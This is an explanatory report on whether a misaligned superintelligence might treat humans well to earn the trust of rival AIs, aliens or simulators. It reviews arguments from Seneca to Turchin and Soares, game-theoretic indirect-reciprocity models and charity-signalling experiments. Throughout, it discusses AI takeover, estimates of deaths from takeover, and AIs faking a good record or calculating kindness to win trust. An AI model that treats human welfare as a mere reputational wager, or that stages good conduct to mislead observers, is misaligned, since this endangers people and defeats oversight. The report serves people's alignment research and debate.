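# Would a powerful AI treat humans well to earn the trust of other powerful agents?

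## What is the argument, and what would have to be true?

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every task. Most of the worry about such systems is that one might be misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from what its makers intended and it cares little or not at all about human welfare for its own sake. If a misaligned superintelligence became strong enough to ignore human resistance, it would have no obvious reason to leave people alone, since it could use the sunlight and matter they live on for its own projects.

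Several writers have proposed a selfish reason for a powerful AI to treat humans well. The AI may someday have to deal with other powerful agents, such as other AIs on Earth, alien civilisations, or someone running its whole world as a simulation. The AI would have this reason if it expected any of them to decide how to treat it partly by how it had treated the weakest agents in its power.

The argument requires the AI to have a goal that other powerful agents can help or hinder, and nearly any goal qualifies. The AI does not need a good character. The field's standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If the argument is right, even that AI would spare humanity, because doing so would get it more paperclips in the end.

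### Reciprocity, reputation and signals

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It explains much of the kindness between selfish agents by direct reciprocity, which means helping those who have helped you or can help you back. The ordinary Golden Rule, to treat others as you would have them treat you, fits this explanation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *The Golden Rule* points out that people in small face-to-face groups notice when someone fails to reciprocate, and quietly pressure anyone who takes more than they give. Humans could not put such pressure on a superintelligence, because they would have little to offer it or withhold from it.

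So the argument needs a third party. In indirect reciprocity, one agent helps another, and a third who learns of it repays the helper. A job candidate might be charming to the interview panel but rude to the receptionist. The receptionist can do nothing about it, but if the panel hears, the candidate may lose the job. The panel is an audience. In the AI case, an audience is a powerful agent whose later conduct towards the AI may depend on how the AI treated humans. The candidate's reputation is what the panel believes about how the candidate will act, based on what it knows of past conduct. The rudeness is a signal, an act from which observers infer a trait they cannot see. Even if the panel doesn't care much about receptionists, it can use the signal to judge what sort of colleague the candidate would be.

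Other powerful agents might also reward an AI for treating humans well because they care about humans. An alien civilisation that valued human lives might reward the AI for preserving them, whatever it thought of the AI's honesty. A civilisation indifferent to humans would respond only if the AI's treatment of them was evidence of how the AI would treat that civilisation.

### Three neighbouring arguments

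It is easy to confuse this argument with three others that reach the same comforting conclusion.

One argument is that AIs will be kind by nature. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has argued that AI will plausibly be at least somewhat "nice", much as humans are somewhat nice to animals. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?* traces the dispute that followed. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned against building superintelligence, replies in *But why would the AI kill us?* that making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as the entire problem of aligning it. This dispute is about what the AI will want, whereas the reputation argument is meant for an AI that does not care about humans. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, separates the two reasons in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He writes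 that AIs that had seized power might keep people alive because they cared a little, or because other powerful entities would compensate them for it. If neither held, he expects everyone would die. If AIs do take over, he guesses that the expected death toll is about half of living people and that the chance of extinction is about 25%.

A related argument relies on humans' power to punish. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, use game-theoretic models to argue that present law traps humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best to disempower or destroy the other even though the conflict would badly harm both. They propose letting AIs make contracts, hold property and bring tort claims, so that the two sides can build up small, repeated, profitable dealings. This is direct reciprocity, and it lasts as long as humans have something to threaten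 or to sell. Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky doubt that it would last long. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all of the big decisions. The humans there will clearly end up in charge, they argue, even though nobody can predict when.

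The last related argument is that humans might survive because the AI can put them to work, as farmers keep cows. Soares replies that one big reason people keep cows is that they cannot yet turn a cow's parts into anything more useful than a cow. Horse numbers fell sharply after cars arrived, and the remaining horses survive largely because some people like them.

If the reputation argument works at all, it should still hold once humans are both harmless and useless. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi contrasts his view with Salib and Goldstein's, which assumes that AIs will want to buy human labour. He argues that even if human labour were completely obsolete and people lived off what they owned, seizing their property would still be a mistake, because every AI would then have to wonder whether it was next.

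### From Seneca to Vinge

The rule behind the argument goes back at least to the first century, when the Roman philosopher Seneca wrote to his friend Lucilius about the treatment of slaves. The core of his advice in the letter, *On Master and Slave*, was "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your betters." Seneca anticipated the objection that a free man has no master. He replied that Lucilius was still young and might yet have one, and pointed out that Hecuba and Croesus had both fallen from royalty into captivity.

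That exchange applies well to AI. A superintelligence could also object that it has no master, and the reply would again be that it cannot be sure of the future. But Seneca's reason for kindness is that fortunes can reverse, and it has little to do with reputation. In his best story, a master put his slave Callistus up for sale with the rejects. Callistus rose in the world, and Seneca saw the old master standing in line at his door and being turned away, so the victim repaid the master himself. For the AI case to follow that pattern, humans would have to regain power over the AI, which a superintelligence could prevent.

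The modern history starts with I. J. Good, the British mathematician who in 1965 described an "intelligence explosion" of machines designing better machines. Good apparently also proposed a "Meta-Golden Rule", but the only source for it here is a parenthesis in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. Vinge (1993) paraphrased the rule in nearly the words of Seneca's English translator, with "superiors" in place of "betters". He called it a wonderful, paradoxical idea that most of his friends did not believe, "since the game-theoretic payoff is so hard to articulate". He clearly remembered hearing of the rule in the 1960s, but he could not find where Good had stated it, so he could not report what payoff Good had in mind. In his notes he asked readers for help and said his enquiries had turned up only some related writing on how to get along with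 extraterrestrials.

Others have since tried to supply one, often by addressing the machines directly. J. Storrs Hall opened his 2007 book *Beyond AI* with a letter urging future AIs to keep the consciences humans had given them, because a conscience would help them cooperate with one another. The longest attempt is *Message to Any Future AI* (2021), by Alexey Turchin of the Foundation Science for Life Extension. It is written mainly for an unfriendly AI and offers around 40 reasons to preserve humanity. Several appeal to humans' usefulness, and others depend on the possibility that a more powerful agent is watching. Turchin estimated that publishing the text would improve humanity's chance of survival by about one per cent.

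### The chain of premises

Vinge's missing payoff becomes easier to discuss once the argument is broken into steps. There must be an audience, and the AI must come within its reach. The audience has to learn how the AI treated humans. It has to change its conduct because of what it learned. And the change has to be worth more to the AI than the price of treating humans well. In symbols:

p(audience) × p(learns) × p(responds) × gain > cost

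Each p is the AI's estimate of a probability, given that the earlier steps hold. For example, p(learns) is the chance that an audience finds out how the AI treated humans, if there is an audience. The term p(responds) is the chance that the audience then treats the AI differently because of what it learned. An alien fleet that would have traded with the AI or attacked it anyway doesn't count. Gain is the value of the difference in treatment, measured by the AI's own goals, which could be as simple as making paperclips. Cost covers both the resources humans use and the danger of leaving them alive, since, as Soares notes, a species that has just built one superintelligence could build another.

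The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an AI expects to control a million units of resources over its lifetime, and treating humans well would use 100 of them. It sees a 10% chance of meeting a powerful audience, a 50% chance that this audience would then learn how it had treated humans, and a 20% chance that an audience that knew would treat it better as a result. Better treatment, such as avoiding a war, would be worth 50,000 units. The three probabilities multiply to 1%, so the expected benefit is 500 units. That is five times the resources needed to treat humans well, so the AI does so.

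Suppose the AI instead concludes that powerful agents almost never care how another powerful agent treated a weak species, so p(responds) is 0.1% rather than 20%. The expected gain falls to 2.5 units, far less than the 100 units the AI gives up by treating humans well. Even if the AI were certain to meet an audience, and certain that the audience would learn everything, the expected gain would be 50 units, half of what is needed.

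A defender can also argue that the AI would give up less by sparing humans. If it gave up one unit instead of 100, an expected gain of 2.5 would be ample. Turchin takes roughly this approach, supposing that the AI need devote only a millionth of its resources to humanity. He describes most of his reasoning as being in the style of Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of God's existence justifies belief because the reward would be so large.

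The wager has a well-known weakness, which Turchin acknowledges. There is a small chance that sparing humans would be penalized as well as a small chance that it would be rewarded, because some agents might think less of an AI that tolerated a useless and possibly dangerous species. If an equal reward and penalty are equally likely, they cancel, and the wager gives the AI no reason to accept even a small loss to spare humans. The inequality should therefore use the net effect. Turchin's answer is that killing everyone is irreversible, while an AI that spares humans can always change its mind. That is a good reason to wait but a weaker reason to spare humans forever, because the value of keeping the option open shrinks as the AI learns which other agents exist and what they want.

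A defender of the argument can add that several audiences might reward the AI for the same good treatment of humans, so the left side should be a sum, with one product for each audience. Turchin's 40 reasons draw on this. Several unlikely rewards are worth more together than any one of them, but they offer less protection if they all fail for the same reason. If powerful minds generally regard weak ones as humans regard poultry, p(responds) would be close to zero for nearly every audience.

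### The audiences, the defenders and the critics

The literature suggests five kinds of agents whose trust a powerful AI might want to earn by treating humans well. Rival AIs on Earth, if any exist, would be well placed to see how it treated humans. The AI's successors, more capable systems that it builds or turns into, might treat it as it treated its makers. Alien civilisations, or AIs they have built, might meet it after millions of years and ask what became of the species that made it. Simulators, hypothetical agents running the world that the AI takes to be real, could watch everything and might be testing it. The strangest candidates are agents in other possible worlds, who could never observe the AI and would have to infer its behaviour by reasoning about minds like its own.

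Turchin appeals to most of these, but mainly to simulators. Assadi makes the case for rival AIs, and accepts that it doesn't hold if a single AI gets far ahead of all the others, because no rival would be left to judge it by how it treated humans. A more recent version of the argument, which proposes a policy of "preserving progenitors", relies mainly on the possibility that the AI will meet aliens. None of these defenders treats the argument as a substitute for building AIs that care about people.

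Soares and Yudkowsky reject the argument. In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares says he is "pretty confident" that it is wrong to suggest a paperclip maximiser might leave humanity a few stars on game-theoretic grounds. In the online supplement to their book, he and Yudkowsky dispute more than one step of the argument. There may be only one dominant AI, or several that merge, which would leave no rivals to observe how it treats humans. If separate AIs do persist, they may be able to inspect one another's minds, and would then learn little more from how each has treated humans. Their main objection, though, is to p(responds). They argue that nobody who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen in his own barn concludes that he is a thief. Similarly, AIs could scrupulously respect each other's property while taking everything humans own, and see no contradiction.

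## In theory, does helping those who cannot repay earn standing?

The hen in Soares and Yudkowsky's example cannot reward a farmer who leaves its eggs alone, and the farmer's neighbours don't reward him either. Game theorists have spent decades working out when the neighbours would reward him. Their models are much simpler than any real society, but the rules are exact, so researchers can add a member who cannot repay help and calculate whether helping that member benefits the helper.

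### Image scoring

*Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) introduced the model from which most later ones descend. Members of a population meet in random pairs of donor and recipient. The donor can either give the recipient a benefit b, at a smaller cost c to itself, or do nothing. The two will almost certainly never meet again, so the recipient can't return the favour. But other members who are watching add a point to the donor's "image score" for helping and subtract one for refusing. When the donor later needs help, the new donor checks that score before deciding whether to give it.

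In one simulation, 100 players started with a random mix of strategies, ranging from helping everyone to helping no one. Each player had only two or three encounters per generation, and players who did better left more offspring. After 166 generations, every player followed the strategy of helping anyone whose score was at least zero.

Nowak and Sigmund then simplified the model until they could solve it on paper. A player's label is now just good or bad, depending on whether the player helped the last time. "Discriminators" help good recipients and refuse bad ones, while defectors never help. A discriminator knows the recipient's label with probability q, and otherwise assumes that it is good. Cooperation can last only if

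q > c/b

Suppose b = 10 and c = 1. A donor who refuses saves 1 now. The next time that player needs help, the new donor will, with probability q, know about the refusal and withhold a benefit of 10. The player therefore loses 10q on average by refusing, which is more than the 1 saved whenever q is above 0.1. The average loss is 5 if half of all donors know about the refusal, but only 0.5 if one in twenty knows, in which case defectors do better.

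This is a simpler form of the previous section's inequality, with q in place of p(learns) and an audience that is certain to exist and respond. The solved model also requires enough future encounters, on average more than (bq + c)/(bq − c) rounds. With b = 10 and c = 1, that is 1.5 rounds if q is 0.5, but 21 rounds if q is 0.11. An AI that expected to meet other powerful agents only once or twice would need them to be well informed.

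Cooperation is harder to sustain in larger populations. When about ten random onlookers saw each act, cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population on average in groups of 20, but only 18% in groups of 100. Nowak and Sigmund also let donors take their own score into account. A selfish agent in this model helps until its reputation is good enough, then stops. The most common strategy was to stop helping once one's own score reached 1 if everyone saw every act, but to carry on up to 4 if only some players did.

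### Refusals that cost nothing

Image scoring has a flaw that matters a great deal for the weak. Observers look only at whether the donor helped, so a donor who refuses a notorious defector loses a point just like one who refuses a generous neighbour. Nowak and Sigmund acknowledged that discriminators lose points this way. A selfish donor should therefore help the defector too, giving up 1 to protect a reputation worth 10. If everyone reasons like this, everyone helps everyone, a bad score no longer deprives anyone of help, and defectors can return.

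Recent work with learning agents does not remove the problem. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), agents under image scoring started out helping nobody and learned to help good recipients. But the programmers had fixed in advance that agents would always refuse bad recipients, which a selfish agent would not do under image scoring.

The usual fix is to judge a refusal by who was refused. Under a rule called simple standing, the only bad act is refusing to help a good recipient. Panchanathan and Boyd found in *A tale of two defectors* (2003) that when players sometimes make mistakes, a standing rule can sustain cooperation but image scoring cannot.

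Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically for such rules in *How should we define goodness?* (2004). They let the judgement depend on the donor's label, the recipient's label and the act, which gives 256 possible ways of judging. Pairing each of these with 16 possible ways of acting gives 4,096 combinations. Eight of them, which researchers call the "leading eight", kept cooperation close to complete and could resist any rare alternative way of acting.

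Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, list what the eight have in common. Good members help good recipients and stay good, while anyone who refuses a good recipient becomes bad. A bad member can recover by helping a good recipient, and a good member may refuse a bad recipient without losing good standing.

They also give a test for whether helping pays in a particular situation:

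[R(C) − R(D)] × Δv > c

R(C) is the chance that observers label the donor good after helping, and R(D) is the same chance after refusing. Δv is the long-run value of a good label. It equals b, the value of being helped once, under both simple standing and stern judging, a stricter member of the eight that counts helping a bad recipient as a bad act.

### The recipient who can never help

Applying the test to a helpless recipient requires knowing how observers label someone who never helps. Glynatsi and colleagues treat a failure to help for lack of resources as an error: the member meant to help, but observers judge the failure as a refusal. In their model everyone is equally prone to such failures. If one member always fails, then under simple standing or stern judging that member is labelled bad after every meeting with a good recipient, and becomes good again only by failing to help a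 bad one. If 90% of the population is good, the helpless member is labelled bad 90% of the time.

In the table, b = 10 and c = 1, everyone sees every act, nobody makes mistakes, and the donor starts with a good label. The last column compares helping the helpless recipient with refusing.

| Rule that observers use | Recipient's label | Donor's label after helping | Donor's label after refusing | Donor's net gain from helping |
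|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Bad | Good | Bad | +9 |
| Simple standing, inability not excused | Bad | Good | Good | −1 |
| Stern judging, inability not excused | Bad | Bad | Good | −11 |
| Either of those two, inability excused | Good | Good | Bad | +9 |

The +9 for image scoring would benefit the weak, but it lasts only while other donors keep acting against their own interest by refusing to help low scorers. Under the more durable rules, helping someone with a bad label never improves a good donor's standing. Four of the leading eight treat it as neutral and four as bad. Under two of the eight, a donor who already has a bad label does gain standing by helping a recipient who also has one. An AI that had taken power by force might be in that position, but it could restore its standing just as well by helping a recipient with a good label.

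The answer then depends on whether observers can recognize a valid excuse for not helping. Panchanathan and Boyd noted that a standing rule requires observers to know something about intent as well as acts. Observers have to distinguish those who couldn't help from those who wouldn't. That is often hard among people, who can pretend to be poor, but it should be easy for an observer comparing humans with a superintelligence.

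Humans might not even need an excuse if they had never had the chance to help or refuse. In Nowak and Sigmund's model, players start with a score of zero, and the winning strategy helps anyone at zero. An alien civilisation might regard humans as newcomers with a clean record, or it might judge them by how they had treated weaker animals.

### Populations with members who cannot help

Biologists have studied populations in which some members can never help, whatever strategy they inherited, because they are, for example, sick or very young. These members, called phenotypic defectors, can make cooperation more stable.

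The reason is a cycle that Nowak and Sigmund found in their long simulations. Discriminators drive out defectors, which leaves nobody to refuse. Members who help everyone then do just as well as discriminators and can spread by chance. When these helpers become common enough, defectors come back and exploit them.

Lotem, Fishman and Stone (1999), in *Evolution of cooperation between individuals*, added phenotypic defectors, who never help anybody, to the simulation and found that discriminating cooperation lasted under a much wider range of conditions. Because defectors were always present, members who helped everyone kept giving up resources to help them. Discriminators refused and kept those resources, so indiscriminate helpers could no longer spread through random drift.

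In *The importance of phenotypic defectors in stabilizing reciprocal altruism* (2001), Tom Sherratt and Gilbert Roberts found the same effect in direct reciprocity. Michael Fishman reached a similar conclusion mathematically in *Indirect reciprocity among imperfect individuals* (2003), for a population in which anyone who tries to help sometimes fails.

These models count against the hope that reputation will protect the weak. The helpless members stabilise cooperation among the others because the others refuse to help them. Observers in the models judge a donor no more harshly for refusing someone who was unable to help than for refusing someone who was unwilling.

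The stabilising effect also depends on the model's other assumptions. In *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (2015), Roberts let members choose their partners, and cooperation reached about 96% without phenotypic defectors. Adding them lowered it to 81%, a fall Roberts considers inevitable when members who don't cooperate are put into a population where almost everyone does. An AI's audiences might well be able to choose their partners, and such a population would not need helpless members to keep its cooperation stable.

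### When observers disagree

So far all observers have agreed on who is good. Under that assumption the leading eight can cope with a lot of noise. Glynatsi and colleagues show that simple standing and stern judging both remain stable as long as

b/c > 1 / [(1 − 2μ)(1 − μₑ)(1 − ε)]

Here μ is the chance that observers assign the wrong label, μₑ the chance that intended help fails, and ε the chance that a refusal looks like help. If all three are 10%, the benefit has to be only about 1.54 times the cost. In the running example, it is ten times the cost.

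Private opinions damage cooperation much more. In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (2018), Christian Hilbe and colleagues gave each member of a population a separate, error-prone view of everyone else. Most of the leading eight strategies then failed to evolve at all, and none led to sustained cooperation.

One mistake can easily spread. Suppose Ben wrongly believes that Carla is bad, so he refuses to help her and thinks he was right to. Dora, who knows that Carla is good, sees an unjustified refusal and marks Ben as bad. When Dora later refuses to help Ben, his friends mark her as bad. Okada, Sasaki and Nakai (2017), in *Tolerant indirect reciprocity can boost social welfare through solidarity with unconditional cooperators*, also found that cooperation became unstable under private judgement and that some rules that work under public judgement failed.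 In their simulations, though, members who helped everyone could survive alongside discriminators.

Laura Schmid, one of Hilbe's co-authors, has tried two repairs with colleagues. In *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (2021), members sometimes forgave at random, either in how they acted or in how they judged. This works well in direct reciprocity, but it did not repair the leading eight. The repair in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (2023) worked better. Members kept a running score for each other and treated anyone above a threshold as good, so one mistaken observation rarely changed a label. This result is encouraging for reputation in general but less so for humans, because an AI's treatment of them might be one entry in its long record, and good conduct towards stronger partners could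 outweigh it.

Observers might also disagree about humans themselves. Let x be the chance that the audience an AI eventually meets regards humans as good, with b and c as before. If the audience uses simple standing, helping humans gains 10x − 1 on average, so it pays whenever x is above 10%. Helping is a cheap precaution here, because nobody objects to it. If the audience uses stern judging, the AI loses standing whenever it helps recipients whom the audience thinks bad. The average gain is 20x − 11, and x has to be above 55%. So an AI that has no idea what other agents think of humans should help them if it expects tolerant judges, and should not if it expects strict ones. (Whether anyone could find out what the AI had done, or the AI could fake the record, is a separate problem.)

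### Who is inside the rule?

Human groups often judge acts towards outsiders differently from acts towards members. *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024) models this with a majority group and a minority group. Observers use one rule for acts within a group and another for acts between groups, which gives 256 pairs of rules. At one extreme, observers approve of whatever a donor does to an outsider.

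Smit and Santos found that when the majority refused to help anyone, the minority could not keep up cooperation even among its own members. A minority that refused everyone did not have the same effect on the majority. Some rules that favoured insiders could still give fairly equal results, but only if members' own behaviour favoured outsiders. When agents had to learn how to behave by trial and error, fewer pairs of rules led to fair cooperation. If the benefits of cooperation were low, fair cooperation also required enough agents to be cooperative from the start.

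The groups can also differ in wealth. Martinez-Vaquero (2023), in *Inequality leads to the evolution of intolerance in reputation-based populations*, models poverty as a higher rate of failed attempts to help, which observers hold against members of the poorer group. Some members are also intolerant, meaning that they judge all outsiders to be bad, refuse to help them, and judge anyone who does help them to be bad. An AI that was kind to humans would lose standing with observers like these.

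Martinez-Vaquero found that greater inequality made it easier for intolerance to spread. In some cases, tolerant members of a poor minority prioritized helping rich people who discriminated against them over helping each other. Redistribution could prevent intolerance if it reduced inequality and came before intolerant members were established. Two of the leading eight norms resisted intolerance in every case, and under both, a member with a bad reputation can recover only by helping someone with a good one. The inequality in this model is mild compared with the gap between humans and a superintelligence, since even the poor group's help sometimes succeeds.

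Groups can also form around shared information. In *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity* (2012), Nakamura and Masuda showed that members come to favour their own group when reputations circulate only inside it. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* summarises a related theory from the psychologist Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues, that people want to look cooperative to their own group because they expect their rewards to come from there. In *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* (2026), Tateishi and Imada reasoned that people should then pay less attention to whether a recipient deserved help when they watch outsiders deal with each other, but their experiment only partly supported this.

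If powerful AIs see each other as one group, the theory implies that each will care how it looks to the others, but not that they will care how any of them treats humans.

*Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity* (2026) has observers form impressions of whole groups, with members grouped by how they behave rather than by a fixed trait like wealth or species. This could be bad for the helpless, because someone who can't help behaves exactly like someone who won't, and an observer who sorts others by behaviour would put the two together.

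In most of these models, the researcher chooses a rule and then works out mathematically whether members would follow it. They would follow a rule that protects the helpless, but also one that leaves them out. If observers always label helpless members as good, an able donor gains by helping them, for the reason given in the last row of the table. This requires only that able members be common enough for a good reputation to be worth having, which with b = 10 and c = 1 means more than a tenth of the population. If observers instead ignore how donors treat the helpless, a donor who helps them loses 1 and gains nothing, and the able members still cooperate with each other. Soares and Yudkowsky think people already apply this second rule to hens.

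So whether helping humans earns standing depends on whether the rule that powerful agents share covers how they treat humans. Powerful agents would have a selfish reason to protect the helpless if they thought they might one day become helpless themselves, as Seneca warned Lucilius he might. The rule would then work as insurance, in which a member gives up 1 unit on meeting someone helpless and receives 10 on becoming helpless. But they could limit the insurance to AIs that had lost their power, since none of them would expect to become human.

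## Do observers trust people and AI agents that are kind to the weak?

Theorists can work out which rules would protect the helpless, but it takes experiments to find out which rules people use. In most of the relevant experiments, a participant gets a chance to help a party who cannot repay, and third parties who know what happened then decide how to treat the participant. The results bear on two easily confused questions: whether observers treat generous people better, and whether generous people are safer to deal with. An observer who cares only about not being cheated has reason to trust generous people only if they are safer to deal with.

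### Giving and later receiving

*Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (Milinski, 2016) describes an early test by Wedekind and Milinski (2000). Eighty Swiss students, in eight groups of ten, played under pseudonyms. In each of six rounds, a student could give up 2 francs so that another student received 4. Donors knew that the recipient could never return the favour, and they could see every choice the recipient had made so far. In seven of the eight groups, the students who received money had better records of giving than those who received nothing.

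Those recipients could not repay their donor, but they could still help other people. Milinski, Semmann and Krambeck (2002) tested giving to more helpless recipients by adding a charity to the game. They split 72 German students into 12 groups and gave each student 35 marks, then worth about £17. In each of 16 rounds, a student could give 2.50 marks to another player, who received 4, and then do the same for UNICEF. The children UNICEF helps would never join the game, but students who gave more to UNICEF still received more from other players than their generosity inside the group would predict.

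Each group also contained an accomplice of the experimenters. Six accomplices always gave to UNICEF and six never did, but the two sets gave to fellow players about equally often. The other players refused to help the non-givers 52% of the time and the givers 30% of the time. At the end, the students elected a delegate to the students' council in a surprise secret ballot. The givers received eight votes and the non-givers received three.

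However, giving to UNICEF earned back only about a third of what it cost. An accomplice who gave every time spent 40 marks and received 12.80 marks more than one who never gave. In the inequality at the start of this report, the gain was therefore smaller than the cost, even though the audience certainly existed and saw everything.

Another experiment that Milinski reviews tested whether observers follow a standing rule or image scoring. It used 23 groups of six students, each with an accomplice who always refused to help. Students who turned the accomplice away were refused help almost as often as image scoring predicts, although under a standing rule they should not have lost reputation. They seem to have expected this, because they made up for it by refusing other players less.

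So people used image scoring, the cruder rule, under which a donor gains even by helping a recipient with a bad record. Milinski's explanation is that a standing rule requires too much information. To know whether a refusal was justified, an observer has to know whether the person refused deserved it, which depends on whether that person's own earlier refusal was justified, and so on. One gap in the record can make this impossible to work out, whereas a running total of good and bad acts is still usable with a few gaps. This is mildly encouraging for the weak, but if people use image scoring because their records are incomplete, powerful AIs with better records might not need it.

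### Trust or reward?

Someone who sends money to a person who gave to charity may expect that person to be honest, or may just think they deserve it. Fehrler and Przepiorka (2013) separated these two motives in *Charitable Giving as a Signal of Trustworthiness*. In a Zurich laboratory, 42 people with 16 Swiss francs each could give 6 francs to Amnesty International, the Red Cross or Médecins Sans Frontières, and 26 did. Another 56 people, also with 16 francs each, then decided how much to send to donors and to non-donors.

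They made each decision in two games. In one, the recipient kept whatever arrived. In the other, the recipient could send money back, and the experimenters tripled any amount returned, so sending money was partly a bet on the recipient's honesty.

In the second game, the observers sent donors 2.45 francs more than non-donors. But they also sent donors 1.96 francs more in the first game, where honesty didn't matter because recipients couldn't send anything back. Some of that money rewarded donors for giving, and some made up for their having less left. Fehrler and Przepiorka also asked the observers how much they expected each type to return, and used the answers to estimate that only 0.45 of the 2.45 francs came from expecting donors to be more trustworthy. A simpler measure, the difference between the two gaps, gave a similar figure of 0.48 francs, but it was not statistically significant.

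By these numbers, trust accounted for less than a fifth of the extra money. The rest depended on the observers' own feelings about charity and fairness. AIs or aliens without such feelings would give only the part due to trust, so experiments that measure only how well observers treat generous people are likely to overstate how well a powerful AI could expect to be treated.

### Are the generous more trustworthy?

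The observers in Zurich were right to expect more from donors. Donors sent back significantly more than non-donors did, even though they had 6 francs less.

Gambetta and Przepiorka (2014), in *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness*, measured the link in a larger experiment. They asked 215 Oxford students to divide £8 with a stranger. Students could be stingy, keeping £7 and giving £1, or generous, keeping £4.50 and giving £3.50. The strangers collected their money and left, so they could not repay the students.

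The students then played a trust game with each other. If the first player declined to trust the partner, the first player ended up with £3. If the first player trusted, they ended up with £5 if the partner was honest and £1 if not. The partner made £6 by being honest and £10 by cheating. Of the students who had been generous to the stranger, 80% were honest, compared with 28% of those who had been mean.

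A purely selfish first player could profit from that difference. At those rates, trusting a generous partner earns £4.20 on average, trusting a mean one earns £2.12, and not trusting earns a guaranteed £3. First players trusted 65% of the time when the partner revealed or claimed a generous choice, 46% of the time when they had no information, and 29% of the time when the partner admitted being mean or stayed silent. About half of the first players, however, ignored the information and trusted either everyone or no one.

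The stakes in these laboratories were a few pounds or francs. Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus (2012), in *Charity as a substitute for reputation*, looked for the same pattern in a real market, the auction site eBay. Sellers there can pledge 10% to 100% of a sale to charity, and eBay's partner organisation handles the payment. Many sellers offered the same item several times, with the same title and starting price, sometimes with a pledge and sometimes without. The researchers compared more than 160,000 such listings from 5,015 sellers.

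Charity pledges helped inexperienced sellers most. Among the quarter of sellers with the least customer feedback, pledging 10% of the price raised the chance of a sale by 12 percentage points and the sale price by 4%. Pledging the whole price raised the chance of a sale by as much as 54 points and the sale price by as much as 25%. The effects were less than a fourth as large for the quarter with the most feedback. Buyers seem to have treated the pledge as a substitute for a track record, since a seller's experience should have made little difference if they had only wanted to support charity.

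The buyers' trust was reasonable, because sellers who attached charity to a larger share of their listings drew significantly fewer complaints. The extra income did not cover the donations, even for newcomers, so a seller who cared only about money had no reason to copy the pledge, which helped keep it informative.

This implies that treating humans well would do the most to earn an AI the trust of agents that knew little else about it. A rival that had traded with the AI for years would already have plenty of evidence about how it behaves, so the AI's treatment of humans would matter less.

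### When kindness looks calculated

The AI in the reputation argument spares humans because others may be watching, and people also behave better when they are watched. In the UNICEF experiment, students in control groups whose donations stayed private gave far less than those who donated publicly. *Factors impacting effective altruism* (2025), which tests several biases in charitable giving, cites a meta-analysis in which feeling observed made people slightly more helpful, and a study in which public donations were 25% larger than private ones.

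Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski (2004) gave each student two pseudonyms for a game in which players could pay into a common pool. Only one of the names carried over into a second game, where a good reputation brought in money. Students paid in much more under the name that would carry over.

Observers might therefore discount public kindness. Gambetta and Przepiorka tested this by telling some students about the trust game before they divided the £8. Of these students, 32% were generous, compared with 20% of those who did not know. Some of the extra generosity was a ploy to win trust, as 11% of the informed students were generous and then cheated, compared with 3% of the rest. These figures imply that the share of generous students who were honest fell from about 85% to about two thirds, though the researchers did not find a statistically significant weakening of the link between generosity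 and honesty in their own test.

First players trusted generous partners much more than partners they knew nothing about when they knew the generosity could not have been calculated. When it might have been calculated, the increase in trust was smaller and no longer significant. The difference between the two increases was not significant either, so the evidence that people trust generosity less when it might be calculated is suggestive at best.

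It is a little stronger for suspicious observers. Gambetta and Przepiorka looked separately at first players who cheated when they were in the partner's position. With no information, these players trusted only 19% of the time. They trusted 63% of the time after generosity that could not have been calculated, and 40% of the time after generosity that might have been. (First players who were honest themselves trusted generous partners about equally in both cases.)

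An audience of selfish AIs would presumably resemble the suspicious group, whose results give the reputation argument some support. Generosity had about half as much effect on trust when it might have been calculated, but it still doubled the level of trust. Trusting a generous partner was also still the more profitable choice. If two thirds of generous partners are honest, trusting one earns about £3.70, compared with £3 for playing safe.

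The Oxford students who knew what was coming still had mixed motives. Most of the generous ones would probably have been generous anyway, so their generosity remained informative. But if every misaligned AI followed the reputation argument and spared its humans, kindness would no longer help an observer tell misaligned AIs from aligned ones.

Observers were also wary of generosity they could not verify. In another version of the Oxford experiment, students could say whatever they liked about how they had divided the £8. Of those who had been mean, 60% claimed to have been generous, and 18 of the 23 liars went on to cheat. Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus found in *Does cheap talk affect market outcomes?* that eBay listings from 2005 and 2006 with unverifiable promises to donate were less likely to sell, although they fetched higher prices when they did. Sellers who made such promises had lower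 quality ratings than sellers whose donations buyers could verify.

### Observers who are much like the donor

In all of these experiments, the observers were fellow students or ordinary customers, who had about as much power as the people they were judging and the same ideas about what counts as kind. The UNICEF experiment relied on this agreement. Milinski, Semmann and Krambeck chose UNICEF because nobody doubted that it was trustworthy, and suggested that giving to a more dubious organisation might have raised a donor's status less. Nobody knows whether powerful AIs would regard humans as a worthy cause.

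The observers also had good information, because they either saw the act themselves or had an experimenter or eBay vouch for it. And the act was a gift from someone who could have done nothing without harming anybody. An AI would mostly be kind to humans by not taking what they have. These experiments did not test that kind of restraint, which people may judge differently from generosity.

How someone treats others is better evidence of how they will treat an observer when those others are similar to the observer. The stranger in the Oxford experiment was much like the first player, so a student who treated the stranger fairly would probably treat the first player fairly too. A powerful AI that saw how another AI treated humans would have to make a less certain inference, from how that AI treats the weak to how it would treat an equal.

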